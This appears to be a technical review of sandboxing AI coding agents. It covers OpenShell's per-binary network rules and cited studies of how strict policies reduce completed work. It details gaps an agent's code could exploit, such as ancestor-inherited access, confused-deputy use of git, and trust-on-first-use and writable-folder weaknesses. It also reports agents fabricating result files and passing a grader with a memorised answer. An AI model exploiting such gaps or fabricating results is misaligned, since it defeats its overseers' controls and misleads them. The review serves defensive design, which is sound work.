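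The slowdown during a run depends on how often the supervisor acts. The Redis database handled about 75,000 requests per second with or without Sandlock's default rules. When the supervisor checked each network message, the median time for a small message and its reply rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. The added delay is negligible next to a model call, which takes 0.1 to 10 seconds.

Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks of whether Sandlock allowed and refused the right things. They tried reading and writing inside and outside the permitted folders, connecting to listed and unlisted hosts, and exceeding process and memory limits. Two others tested whether one stage of a pipeline could read a private folder while another couldn't. All ten gave the intended result. These were tests of basic function by Sandlock's own developers, so they provide little evidence about how it would withstand a determined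 attacker.

Data still passes between stages. In a pipeline, a compromised first stage can send misleading data to the second, even if the second can't open any of the first's files. The bug fix has the same problem, because pip writes the packages that the tests later load. A poisoned package still runs during the tests, although removing their network access limits what it can do.

Someone also has to decide where one stage ends and the next begins. Coding agents often join several steps in one command line, such as `git pull && pip install -r requirements.txt && pytest`. A harness that runs this line as a single command has to give it every permission the three steps need. It could instead offer the model separate tools for fetching, installing and testing, each with a fixed policy. The harness should choose the policy itself, because planted instructions could lead the model to run the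 tests with the installer's permissions.

### Giving scripts fewer rights than the agent

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawLess*, propose a design that assigns rights by level of trust. They assume that an agent will eventually turn malicious, and that scripts it downloads or writes are even more likely to be harmful. Their system has three scopes: the sandbox for such scripts, the agent itself, and the monitor that enforces the rules. For any file, process or connection e, the permissions must satisfy:

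`P(e, Sandbox) ⊆ P(e, Agent) ⊆ P(e, Monitor)`

P(e, s) is the set of actions that scope s may take with e. A script can never have a right that the agent lacks. The agent is not allowed to execute scripts in its own scope, so they have to run in the sandbox. In the bug fix, the agent could keep its connection to the model while the test suite ran without network access.

But ClawLess has only three scopes, so it can't give each tool its own rights. If pip and the tests both ran in the sandbox scope, they would share pip's hosts, and the first inclusion would require the agent to have access to them too. Lu and colleagues allow more scopes, but a policy with one scope per tool would start to resemble SELinux's domains.

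ClawLess can also change a rule based on what the agent has already done. For example, it can let the agent use the network until the agent reads a sensitive file, then block it from sending anything out. A fixed policy would have to forbid either the file or the network from the start. But if the block covered every outgoing connection, it would also cut the agent off from its model, so a usable policy would need an exception for the model provider. The file's contents could then still reach the provider.

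Before a policy takes effect, a solver (a program that checks logical statements) tests it for conflicts with the general rules. It would catch a policy that let the agent execute a script directly. The solver does not check the code that enforces the policy. Lu and colleagues report no experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how much ClawLess slows an agent down, how often it blocks legitimate work or whether it stops real attacks.

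## How a per-binary rule recognises the program

A rule that lets git, but not the tests, reach GitHub works only if the sandbox can recognise git. OpenShell uses the kernel's record of which executable file each process is running. It checks that file against a fingerprint and looks for its path in the policy.

### From a connection to a decision

Suppose the agent runs `git fetch` through bash. git leaves the network connection to a helper program in its own folder, so the process that contacts GitHub isn't running `/usr/bin/git` at all. OpenShell's *Policy Language*, a design document from April 2026, gives the order in which the proxy handles such a request:

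1. It finds the process that owns the connection. The proxy takes the port number that the connection came from, looks it up in the kernel's table of connections, and searches the agent's process tree for the process that holds that connection open. Here it finds git's helper.
2. It reads from the kernel which executable the process is running.
3. It follows the parent processes upwards and notes their executables too. The helper's ancestors are git, bash and the agent.
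4. It computes a SHA-256 hash of each executable and compares it with the hash it recorded the first time it saw that file. SHA-256 turns a file's contents into a 256-bit number. In practice, any change to the file produces a different number, so the hash works as a fingerprint. If a hash has changed, the proxy refuses the connection.
5. It looks for a policy block that lists the host, the port and at least one of the executables. The `github_fetch` block in the earlier policy lists `github.com`, port 443 and `/usr/bin/git`. The helper isn't on the list, but its parent is, so the block matches.
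6. It allows the connection and applies any rules about individual requests. If no block matches, it refuses.

As a formula, the decision is:

`allow(p, h) = intact(p) and (h is in H(b) for some b in chain(p))`

Here chain(p) contains the executables of process p and its ancestors in the sandbox, and H(b) gives the hosts the policy allows for binary b. The condition intact(p) is true if the fingerprints match. The rule needs only one listed executable anywhere in the chain.

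According to the documentation NVIDIA published by November 2026, OpenShell keeps this logic and closes two gaps. It now denies the connection if the evidence about a file's integrity is missing or contradictory, and it no longer accepts the text of a command line as proof.

A command line is the text that started a process, such as `python3 -m pip install`. In April, OpenShell could authorise a connection by matching this text. If `node` was running the script `/usr/local/bin/claude`, a rule for that script applied, even though the kernel reported `node`. In May, NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices* still described the proxy as reading command lines for this purpose. OpenShell now uses them only to help people diagnose problems. The change is sensible because whoever starts a program chooses its command line, and in a sandbox that may be hostile code. However, OpenShell can no longer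 distinguish between two scripts run by the same interpreter.

In the fifth step, every program in a block gets access to every host in it, so editing a block during a session can grant more access than intended. For example, if a developer adds `uv`, an alternative to pip, to the existing block for Python packages so that it can reach `pypi.org`, `uv` also gets access to the download server. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell rejects the whole update unless it lists every program-host pair it would create. The developer can put a narrower permission in a separate block. The same check covers an empty list of programs, which OpenShell treats as "any program".

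### Name, path, hash, signature or label

OpenShell identifies a program by path and hash together. Other systems use its name, a publisher's signature or a security label. They differ in what happens when a file moves or changes:

| A rule identifies the program by | If the real program moves or gets a new name | If another program takes its place | After an ordinary update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Doesn't recognise it after a change of name | Accepts the impostor | Still recognises it |
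| Path | Doesn't recognise it | Accepts the impostor | Still recognises it at the same path |
| Hash | Still recognises it | Rejects the impostor | Rejects it until someone records the new hash |
| Signature | Still recognises it | Rejects the impostor, unless the same publisher signed it | Still recognises it if the publisher signed the update |
| Security label | Usually recognises it, if the label moves with the file | Depends on who may write to the file or change its label | Still recognises it if the installer sets the label |

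A file's name is the weakest evidence of which program is running, because anyone who can create a file can call it `git`. A path is better, but its reliability depends on who can write to the folder. If agent-generated code can't write to `/usr/bin`, whatever is at `/usr/bin/git` came from the person who set up the sandbox.

A hash identifies a file's exact contents, so it catches every replacement, but a harmless update also changes it. Someone who wrote hashes into a policy would have to revise it each time git released a security fix. Signatures avoid this work because the publisher signs each new version. But a rule that accepts anything from one publisher may also accept an old version with a known flaw, or a different program from the same company. Signatures are also less practical on Linux, where distributions usually sign whole packages rather than the individual executables inside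 them.

SELinux stores a file's label with the file instead of working it out from the path each time. Overwriting the file's contents leaves the label in place, so the label is trustworthy only if the policy also controls who can write to the file.

In OpenShell's policy format, each entry for a program has a single field, `path` (NVIDIA). The entry can't include a hash, signature or label, so the policy doesn't need editing when the program is updated between sessions. OpenShell computes the hash itself while the sandbox is running, which lets it detect if the program is replaced during the session.

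The path in the rule has to be the one that the kernel reports. Python projects often keep their packages in a virtual environment, a folder with its own `python` command. That command is often a link to the system's interpreter, so the log may show `/usr/bin/python3.12` instead of a path inside the project. NVIDIA recommends narrow patterns for paths that vary between virtual environments.

### Trust on first use

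Accepting a fingerprint the first time and rejecting later changes is called trust on first use. SSH uses it too. The first time someone connects to a server, SSH shows the server's fingerprint and asks whether to accept it, then warns them if it later changes. OpenShell records the fingerprint of whatever file it first finds at an authorised path, without asking anyone to confirm it.

The method therefore can't detect a program that was replaced before it first used the network. If a poisoned package replaced git before then, OpenShell would record the replacement's fingerprint and keep accepting it. The file policy has to prevent this by making `/usr` read-only. Otherwise, the network policy couldn't rely on the path `/usr/bin/git`.

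For a program in a read-only folder, the fingerprint adds little protection against code inside the sandbox, which can't change the file anyway. It still helps if something outside the sandbox replaces the file. The fingerprint matters more for programs in writable folders, where it is the main protection after the first use.

As of March 2026, NVIDIA's default policy listed eight program paths in its block for installing Python packages. Four of them were in `/sandbox`, the agent's working folder, which the same policy made writable (NVIDIA). They were listed because the project's virtual environment is in that folder and `uv` can download entire Python interpreters into it.

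One of the four entries was the pattern `/sandbox/.uv/python/**`, which covers every executable below that folder, including any added later. OpenShell has no earlier fingerprint to compare a new file with, so any code that can write to the folder can add its own program, and the rule will cover it. A reviewer should check which program entries overlap with writable folders and treat those entries as much weaker rules.

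Trust on first use can also block legitimate work. If the agent installs a newer version of an authorised program at the same path, the hash changes and the program loses its network access. NVIDIA's remedy is to restart the sandbox runtime after a deliberate replacement, so that OpenShell records the new hash. An agent working overnight would need someone to restart the runtime, or it would have to finish the task without that program's network access.

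### Two programs in one interpreter

In the bug fix, ideal per-binary rules would permit 4 of the 16 possible pairs of program and host. OpenShell can't be that strict if the developer uses pip. Both pip and pytest are written in Python, so `python3 -m pip` and `python3 -m pytest` run the same executable. To let pip contact `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`, the policy must list the Python interpreter. The tests can then contact both hosts too, which raises the number of permitted pairs from 4 to 6.

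The fingerprint covers only the interpreter, so it is the same whether Python runs pip, the project's tests or a script that the agent wrote a minute ago.

Even a policy that lists pip separately may not work as its author expects. An example in NVIDIA's policy guide allows `/usr/bin/pip` and `/usr/local/bin/uv` to reach PyPI. But `/usr/bin/pip` is normally a short script that the kernel runs with Python, so the running executable is Python. Now that rules no longer check command lines, the pip entry would probably never match. The developer would see refused connections from `python3` in the log, and the obvious fix would be to add Python to the list.

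JavaScript has the same problem. The complete example in NVIDIA's policy reference lists `node` for both GitHub's API and the npm package registry, so any script that runs in `node` can read from both services. The npm entry is hard to avoid because npm is a JavaScript program that runs in `node`.

Per-binary rules distinguish programs best when each program has its own executable and does a narrow job. This is roughly true of git but not of interpreters, which run much of the code that no one has read in an agent's session.

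### What ancestor matching adds

If OpenShell checked only the process that owns a connection, a rule for `/usr/bin/git` would fail, because git's helper makes the connection. Whoever writes the policy would have to list every helper that each program uses. Ancestor matching avoids this work, because the rule for git also covers its helper.

But the rule applies to all descendants, and OpenShell's policy format has no way to limit it to particular ones. The agent needs the model API, so the policy has to list the agent's executable for that host. The agent is also an ancestor of every program it starts. git, pip and the tests can therefore all reach the model API, which adds three pairs and brings the total to 9:

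| Program | Model API | `github.com` | `pypi.org` | `files.pythonhosted.org` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Needed | – | – | – |
| git | Allowed through the agent | Needed | – | – |
| pip | Allowed through the agent | – | Needed | Needed |
| Tests | Allowed through the agent | – | Allowed through Python | Allowed through Python |

A program that the agent has just compiled gets the model API too. It isn't on any list, but its ancestor is.

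These extra pairs carry a risk even when the model provider is reputable. In May, NVIDIA warned that an agent could use a stolen or hard-coded key with a provider that the network policy allows. Anyone can open an account with a provider, so data sent with such a key might end up in a stranger's account. At the time, NVIDIA recommended sending model calls to an internal address, `inference.local`, where OpenShell added the real key. But the proxy handled that address before it consulted the policy, so rules about binaries didn't limit which programs could use it. In the November documentation, the policy has to allow both the provider's own address and the calling program.

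In the default policy from March, the block for Python packages also includes `github.com`, because some Python builds are published there, and it doesn't restrict individual requests. For a bug fix with Claude Code as the agent, this gives both pip and the tests access to GitHub, raising the total from 9 to 11 pairs. As written, the policy gives the tests broader access to GitHub than git has, because git's own block permits only fetching.

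The same policy lists `/bin/bash` as one of three programs that may use NVIDIA's own model service. An agent runs most of its commands through a shell, so bash is an ancestor of nearly every process the agent starts. Under ancestor matching, that entry could open the service to almost every program in the session. A rule for another launcher could have a similar effect.

NVIDIA has since moved these lists from its documentation into the files of the image the sandbox starts from (NVIDIA). Anyone who relies on the default should print the policy in force with `openshell policy get <name> --full`.

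Another NVIDIA policy, for its NemoClaw software, is tighter because it lists only `claude` for Anthropic's API and leaves out `node`. This blocks JavaScript programs that start independently of the agent, but the agent's descendant processes can still reach the API. The policy partly compensates by allowing only POST requests to the paths for model calls on Anthropic's API, and only GET requests to `sentry.io`, a service that collects error reports.

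Some per-binary rules do not extend to a program's descendants. For example, Anthropic has the administrator install an AppArmor profile for `/usr/bin/bwrap` so that bubblewrap can create namespaces on recent versions of Ubuntu. The permission covers bubblewrap but not the commands it runs in the sandbox. This works because bubblewrap creates the namespaces itself, whereas git hands its connection to a helper.

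A developer can remove some of the extra pairs. `uv` has its own compiled executable and downloads packages itself, so the policy can list `uv` and leave Python out. The tests then lose access to PyPI's two hosts, and the total falls from 9 to 7. This works only if `uv` isn't an ancestor process of the tests, as it would be if it launched them. Running the harness outside the sandbox, as Claude Code does, removes the model API from the sandbox's policy.

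### The objection to matching names

Wang and Zheng explain that Sandlock's check on command arguments isn't a security boundary because "matching a binary name cannot stop adversarial code". The objection applies to any rule that recognises programs by name.

How serious this is depends on whether the rule forbids or permits. If a rule forbids `curl` from using the network, a script with its own networking code can still connect, because the rule applies only to `curl`. This is a familiar weakness of denylists. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge it in *ActPlane* for their own system, which can match programs by name. A custom Git client avoids a rule about the command `git`, although the system can still observe the client's connections.

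A rule that checks only the command the agent typed is weaker still. *clash 0.5.1*, the documentation of a tool that adds such rules to Claude Code, gives the example of a ban on `git push`, which doesn't apply if the agent runs `make deploy` and that command calls `git push`. The tool's separate file and network limits do cover child processes.

When a rule allows only a named program to connect, an attacker gains nothing by writing a new version of that program. If only git may connect to GitHub, for example, OpenShell refuses a custom client. The attacker would have to make the client pass as git. Renaming the client isn't enough, because OpenShell compares the full path. Putting it at `/usr/bin/git` fails because the folder is read-only, and if the file did change after its first use, its fingerprint would no longer match.

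The fingerprint check depends on the rest of the sandbox. A fingerprint describes a file on disk, not the memory of a running process, so if one process could alter another's memory, the altered process could still pass the check. OpenShell's system-call filter guards against this. It also blocks the usual ways of running a program that exists only in memory, which would have no ordinary path to compare with the policy. Because the sandbox blocks direct connections, a program that fails the check can't bypass the proxy.

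Deny by default therefore answers much of Wang and Zheng's objection. If `/usr/bin` is read-only, a rule for `/usr/bin/git` gives an impostor no access of its own. The impostor can still inherit access from an ancestor process, and it can try to use the real git's access.

### When an allowed program acts for other code

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of code that lacks them. In the bug fix, a test script can't connect to GitHub directly, but it can start git. The connection then comes from the real git, at the right path and with the right fingerprint, so OpenShell allows it.

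The total of 9 pairs counts only a program's own access and what it gets from its ancestors, so it excludes this route. With the access they gain by starting git, the tests can reach all four hosts, as they could with a shared allowlist. In OpenShell, every program in the sandbox has the same file access, so the policy can't let the agent's shell start git without letting the tests start it too.

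Per-binary rules still limit the form of the access. The script has to work through git, and git can send only what its block permits. The earlier policy lets git fetch only one repository, which the tests can already read on the disk, so a hostile script would gain almost nothing. NVIDIA's baseline policy for Deep Agents, by contrast, gives full access to `github.com`. If git also had a credential that allowed pushing, the script might be able to send the project's code to GitHub. A reviewer judging a per-binary rule should therefore assume that the least trustworthy code in the sandbox is directing the program.

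This is harder to judge for programs that can do many things. *refactor(sandbox): remove binary path allowlisting entirely* (cgwalters, 2026) proposed removing binary matching from OpenShell, arguing that many allowed programs can run arbitrary code inside themselves. Running that code doesn't change the executable on disk, so its fingerprint still matches. The proposal was closed after a maintainer asked for a wider discussion among contributors first, and the November documentation still includes binary matching.

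An ideal rule would allow the connection only if git is running and the agent's shell started it directly. TOMOYO's histories can express this rule. OpenShell's ancestor matching cannot, because listing an ancestor can add access but never remove it. Running each command in its own sandbox is a simpler way to avoid the problem.

There seems to be no published controlled test of per-binary network rules for agents. NVIDIA's documentation explains the checks but reports no experiments, and Wang and Zheng measured only Sandlock's speed and basic functions. Zheng and colleagues did test kernel-level rules on agents, but those rules covered the agents' actions in general rather than which program may contact which host. A direct test would give the same agent the same tasks and the same poisoned packages, once with a shared list of hosts and once with per-binary rules, and compare the attack and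 task success rates. Without such a test, a developer can use the pair counts to see how many routes are open, but not how often an attacker would manage to use one.

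## What strict policies cost in completed work

A strict policy can stop an agent from finishing legitimate work. Two studies, published in August and November 2026, measured this effect using the task success rate, the share of legitimate tasks that an agent completes. Davidovich and colleagues ran 12 coding agents under increasingly strict policies, without any attacks. The strictest policy lowered the success rate by about 14 percentage points on average. Joos and Pradel ran one agent with several defences, both with and without attacks. Refusing everything that a short list didn't allow lowered the rate by almost 65 points. Most of the difference between these two results comes from what the policies' lists contained.

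### Twelve agents under three policies

Davidovich and colleagues built Boundary-Bench, a tool that adds an enforced policy to an existing benchmark. They applied it to Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling old software, repairing a git repository or training a small model. OpenAI's models ran in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code, xAI's Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, and four others in a harness called Terminus-2. Each pair of model and harness attempted every task three times under each of three policies, which makes 9,612 runs:

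- Under the control policy, the agent was root, could write anywhere and had open network access.
- Under the non-root policy, it had an ordinary account and couldn't use `sudo`.
- Under the strict policy, it also couldn't write outside the workspace, temporary folders and the harness's own folders. A proxy limited the network to 205 domains.

The agents could read files everywhere under all three policies, so the study doesn't measure how much hiding files reduces completed work. Nobody told the agents about the policy.

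All 12 pairs completed fewer tasks under the strict policy, and all 12 cost more to run. These four show the range:

| Model and harness | Success, control | Success, strict | Change in points | Change in cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% | 74.9% | −7.1 | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% | 74.2% | −9.7 | +29% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% | 53.9% | −18.0 | +16.0% |
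| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% | 55.1% | −18.3 | +21.4% |

Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but by far the largest rise in cost. With only three attempts per task, small differences between pairs mean little.

Removing root access caused most of the drop in success. Averaged over the 12 pairs, success was 73.7% under the control policy, 61.4% without root and 59.4% under the strict policy. The strict policy's added limits on files, network and privileges lowered success by only about 2 more points, and because they were added together, the results don't show how much each contributed. The limits might have had a larger effect if Davidovich and colleagues had added them before removing root, because an ordinary account already can't write to system folders. Many developers run agents under their own account and not as root, so for them, adding limits like these may lower success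 by closer to 2 points than 14.

### Impossible tasks and faulty graders

Some of the lost tasks were impossible under the strict policy. To find them, Davidovich and colleagues replayed the benchmark's own solution to each task with the policy in force. Those solutions still worked for 50 of the 89 tasks. For another 32, they wrote new solutions that stayed within the rules. The remaining seven had no permitted solution. Six required the agent to write to a protected location, for example to install a program in `/usr/local/bin`. The seventh needed a file from Hugging Face, which wasn't among the 205 allowed domains.

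Faulty grading accounted for a little more of the loss. Terminal-Bench grades agents with automatic checks, and five of these checks required something that the policy blocked but the task didn't ask for. In one task, agents had to build the database program SQLite and make it available as a command. The check looked for it only in root's search path, so all 36 strict runs failed. Once the check also accepted a copy in the workspace, 80.6% passed.

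A second repair raised another task from 0% to 19.4%, and the other three changed nothing. In one of those three, every agent installed the statistics software and calculated the right averages, but left the software where only its own script could find it, so the check couldn't load it from a new session. That was a real failure, since a colleague would have had the same problem.

The graders could also be too lenient. The task that needed the Hugging Face file asked for the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) in a dataset. In one strict run, the agent never obtained the dataset but submitted the exact number, perhaps from memory, and passed. Thirteen runs of this task passed with that number.

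The published averages allow a rough split of the 14.3 points lost under the strict policy:

| Source of the loss | Points |
|---|---|
| Seven tasks that the policy made impossible | 5.7 |
| Faulty graders | 1.2 |
| Failures on tasks that could still be solved | 7.4 |

Only the last row reflects how well the agents coped. The model providers' safety filters also ended 73 runs, but they didn't intervene more often under stricter policies, so they probably don't explain the losses.

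### Predicting which tasks will suffer

The damage was concentrated in the 32 tasks whose original solution no longer worked. Success on them fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the average run cost 2.59 times as much as under the control policy. On the 50 tasks whose original solution still worked, success fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could easily be due to chance, and costs were 1.14 times as high.

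A developer can test a policy before giving an agent any work. For the Python project, the developer could take a bug that has already been fixed and repeat the fetch, installation and tests inside the sandbox. If those steps work, the policy probably won't block much work on similar bugs. If they fail, the errors show which entries the policy is missing.

File and privilege limits alone broke 15 of the 32 original solutions, and network limits alone broke 6. The other 11 ran into both. These counts don't measure how much each restriction reduced success.

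Many of the blocked steps were more habitual than necessary. One solution saved the user's name in root's `.gitconfig`, which the agent could no longer write to. The replacement set git to use a home folder inside the workspace. Another solution downloaded standard tools that it didn't need.

The network list allowed 205 domains, including only 9 of the 30 that the benchmark's solutions used. Davidovich and colleagues left off the other 21 so that the list wouldn't be tailored to the benchmark. Agents could usually get the same material from a permitted host, but finding it took time. A team writing a policy for its own project would have no reason to leave out a host it knew the work required. These losses come from a poor list, and adding the missing host fixes them without changing the default.

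The bug fix should resemble the 50 tasks that were barely affected, because it installs its packages inside the project, doesn't need root and uses well-known hosts on the study's list. It would be an exception if a package needed a missing compiler.

### How a refusal becomes a failed task

Agents rarely gave up when the policy got in their way. On the 82 tasks that could still be solved, with the repaired graders, the runs ended like this:

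| Outcome | Control | Non-root | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

About 59% of the extra failures under the strict policy were timeouts and 37% were wrong solutions. Successful runs under the strict policy used 26% more tokens than successful runs of the same task by the same agent under the control policy.

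Retries explain some of the wasted time. The policy blocked at least one action in 675 of the 2,051 strict runs for which Davidovich and colleagues had complete records. Runs that hit the network limits had 10.5 blocked requests on average, compared with 1.4 for privilege limits and exactly one for file limits. One run retried the same blocked destination 86 times. Some of these retries probably came from programs such as package installers, which automatically retry failed downloads. A refused connection can look like a temporary fault, whereas "read-only file system" suggests a permanent restriction, and no agent repeated an action after that error.

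To study workarounds to strict policies, Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks, 100 times each under the control policy and 100 times each under the strict one, then read all 200 strict runs. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks under the strict policy. Success stayed at 84% on a task that involved compiling a C compiler, but fell from 90% to 29% on one that involved training an image classifier. They attributed 97% of the added cost to workarounds, such as building tools from source or finding substitute data. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

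A longer time limit might let some of these runs succeed. It would probably help the models in Terminus-2 most, because they accounted for most of the extra timeouts. The models in Codex mostly finished in time with a wrong solution.

The harness can matter as much as the policy. Davidovich and colleagues swapped the harnesses of two models:

| Model | Harness | Control | Strict | Loss in points |
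|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Grok Build | 82.0% | 74.9% | 7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | Codex | 76.8% | 62.9% | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 71.9% | 53.9% | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Grok Build | 34.5% | 25.5% | 9.0 |

Under strict policies, Grok 4.5 lost almost twice as much completed work in Codex as in its usual harness. Luna appears to lose less in Grok Build, but only because it completed so few tasks there to begin with. Harnesses differ in the instructions and tools they give the model and in how they report errors, and the comparison can't show which of these made the difference. A team should therefore test the specific combination of model and harness it plans to use.

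### Explaining the refusal to the agent

From an error such as "Operation not permitted", a model can't determine whether it used the wrong command, lacks a privilege or was blocked by a sandbox. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that agents in the Cursor code editor kept repeating the same blocked command. Cursor's team changed the harness to name the restriction responsible and, in some cases, suggest asking for more access. The agents then recovered much better and scored higher on Cursor's internal benchmark, although the article gives no figures. Zheng and colleagues likewise designed ActPlane to return a reason with each refusal.

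*MetaPermit* (2026) describes experiments with 70 attack cases in which a policy refused at least one tool call. The agent still completed the user's task in 50% of cases when it received a structured explanation, and in 32.5% when it learned only that the call had been denied. The explanations didn't help the attackers, who failed in every case with either message.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five Qwen models on simulated customer-service requests. The models completed 72.7% of requests without the policy, 68.9% when refusals gave no reason, and 70.9% when refusals named the broken rule and included a hint. Adding the explanation helped four of the models, but the largest model's completion rate fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. Each model attempted each task only once under each condition, so that drop could be due to chance.

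An error message can help an agent more by naming a remedy than by naming the cause. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) compares several messages for a missing permission. None of the agents recovered when the message gave only the cause, 28% did when it read "Please re-authorize to continue", and 53% did when it named the login tool to use.

A sandbox often can't suggest a fix because it refused the action intentionally. The best outcome is then for the agent to stop and report the problem. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) tests whether agents do this, using two models and six coding tasks each, in which a data service refused access. With a software layer that changed how errors reached the model, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without the layer, the two models reported it in 67% and 50% of runs and wrote a made-up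 result file in 33% and 50%. These samples are very small. An invented result is worse than an unfinished task because somebody may rely on it.

Davidovich and colleagues gave their agents no explanations, so some of the 7.4 points lost on solvable tasks may come from unclear errors rather than the restrictions themselves.

### AgentBouncer's fixed rules and its judge

AgentBouncer, the system that Joos and Pradel built, combines a short allowlist with a language model that judges requests the list doesn't cover. It uses seccomp to pause each relevant system call, then decides as follows:

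1. If the judge has already decided the same request during this run, AgentBouncer reuses the answer.
2. If not, it checks 60 preset rules. All of them allow something that ordinary programs need, such as running programs in `/bin` or reading libraries in `/lib`.
3. If none matches, it checks whether the judge has already approved a whole folder that contains the file.
4. If that fails too, it asks the judge. The judge sees the user's task, the current command, the agent's stated reason and the request, and considers whether the request is necessary and whether it is safe.

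The judge should refuse an unsafe request even if the task seems to need it, but it can allow a clearly safe one even if the need is uncertain. A refused system call returns a permission error, and AgentBouncer notes the judge's refusals in the tool's output.

In an average run without an attack, the judge made only 7.8 of the roughly 28,000 decisions. AgentBouncer still lengthened the run from 60 to 108 seconds, mostly because of the wait for the judge. The extra model calls cost less than half a cent.

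For the attacks, Joos and Pradel took 85 harmful goals, such as deleting a system file or sending data to an attacker's server. They delivered each goal in four ways: through planted instructions, a malicious tool, a script already on the machine and a booby-trapped repository. This gave 340 attacks, each paired with a bug from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real GitHub issues with hidden tests. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that took effect, and two measures from runs without an attack:

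| Defence | Attack success | Task success | Harmless tool calls that the defence made fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% | – |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% | 0.25% |
| AgentBouncer without the judge | 0.00% | 8.24% | 13.91% |
| AgentSpec | 28.82% | 63.53% | 25.87% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | 11.47% | 1.18% | 71.57% |

LlamaGuard-Tool uses a model to classify each tool call as safe or unsafe before it runs. It stopped about as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but blocked so many calls that the agent could hardly work.

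AgentBouncer did not measurably reduce task success. Most of the 36 attacks that got through did something that wasn't clearly malicious, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without sending it anywhere. A judge also makes mistakes that a fixed rule wouldn't. In one run, when a command tried to read a harmless file under `/sys`, a folder of kernel information, the judge approved access to the whole folder. A malicious tool could then read a kernel setting there without the judge checking the request.

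### Why removing the judge was so costly

Without the judge, AgentBouncer refused everything outside the 60 preset rules. It stopped every attack, but task success fell from 72.94% to 8.24%. This drop is weak evidence about how a policy written for the job would perform, because the preset rules didn't allow the agent to write to the repository, so it couldn't fix bugs in the source code. The few successes came from agents that submitted a correct patch without changing the files, so success was zero if only runs that changed the source code count.

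Joos and Pradel intended the 60 rules to work with the judge, not as a complete policy. The rules cover what almost any program needs, and the judge handles whatever depends on the task. Every policy for the bug fix in the earlier sections allows writes to the project folder and to a location for temporary files. Adding those two entries to the 60 rules would have removed the most obvious obstacles, but Joos and Pradel didn't test a list fitted to the repository, so we don't know how far the success rate would have recovered.

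The 0% attack success rate also applies only to that narrow list, and a wider one might let some attacks through. But most of the attack goals that Joos and Pradel describe involve system files, credentials or an attacker's server, and allowing writes to the project wouldn't give access to those.

Joos and Pradel's stronger argument against fixed lists is that one task may need an action that would be harmful in another. An agent asked to add a folder to PATH has a good reason to change `~/.bashrc`, the shell's start-up file, while an agent asked to update a README doesn't. A single list for both tasks would either block the first agent from changing the file or allow the second to change it. Joos and Pradel accept that a fixed policy may be enough when the work follows a known pattern. Fixing bugs in one repository comes fairly close to that.

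Sankar and colleagues separate the effect of the default more clearly from that of the list of permitted actions. They tested LEANGUARD, which refuses any tool call that no rule permits. When agents were allowed to read records but not change anything, their success on harmless tasks in a set of security tests fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Success stayed the same in the telecom part of the tests, where the harmless tasks needed no changes. The default was the same in both cases, so the difference depended on whether the list covered the work. The tests used small models making tool calls, not coding agents in an operating-system sandbox, but the same reasoning applies to AgentBouncer's 60 rules.

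### A denylist that blocked Python

A policy can reduce how much work an agent completes even if it allows actions by default. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) introduced AgentSpec, which lets users write rules that name an event, a condition and a response. One of their examples applies to money transfers and requires the user to confirm if the recipient isn't a family member. An action that matches no rule goes ahead, so the rules work as a denylist.

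In the original evaluation, AgentSpec stopped more than 90% of unsafe code runs. That test used only risky instructions, so it didn't measure how often the rules would interrupt harmless programming. In a separate test with simulated household robots, the rules lowered success on safe tasks from 58.62% to 54.26%.

When Joos and Pradel applied the coding rules to real bug fixes, one rule blocked every command that ran `python`. The agent could still edit files but often couldn't run the tests or its own scripts. More than a quarter of harmless tool calls failed, and task success was about 8 points lower than without a defence. The rule happened to stop attacks that relied on a Python script, but it did nothing against malicious tools, whose calls matched no rule, and 89.41% of those attacks succeeded.

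The comparison is somewhat unfair to AgentSpec. AgentSpec's rules were written for an agent that mainly uses a Python interpreter, so Joos and Pradel had to translate them for an agent that uses a shell. They also replaced requests for human approval with automatic refusals. In the original test, reviewers approved 58 of the 333 flagged programs that looked harmless to them, and automatic refusal would have blocked all 58.

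AgentSpec made almost twice as many harmless calls fail as AgentBouncer did without its judge, yet the agent completed 63.53% of its tasks under AgentSpec and only 8.24% under AgentBouncer. A fix can still be correct if the agent can't test it, but it is usually lost if the agent can't save it, so the number of refusals in a log is a poor guide to how much work a policy prevents. A reviewer should look for blocked steps that a task needs, even if they appear only once. Audit mode can reveal such steps before the policy starts refusing them.

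Neither main study compares per-process with per-binary rules. Boundary-Bench applies the same limits to every program the agent starts, and AgentBouncer's preset rules don't give git different network access from Python. Per-binary rules permit fewer connections than a shared list of the same hosts, so agents will probably complete no more work under them. Any further drop in completed work should come mainly from entries that name the wrong program, such as `/usr/bin/pip` instead of Python. In the bug fix, that mistake would stop the installation at its first download, and the replay of an old fix would reveal it before the agent started.

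## How people write, approve and loosen strict policies

Replaying an old bug fix inside the sandbox produces a list of refusals, which somebody has to turn into rules. The rules need revisiting when a project starts using a package from a new host, an update moves a tool to a different path, or the agent tries something nobody expected. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring.

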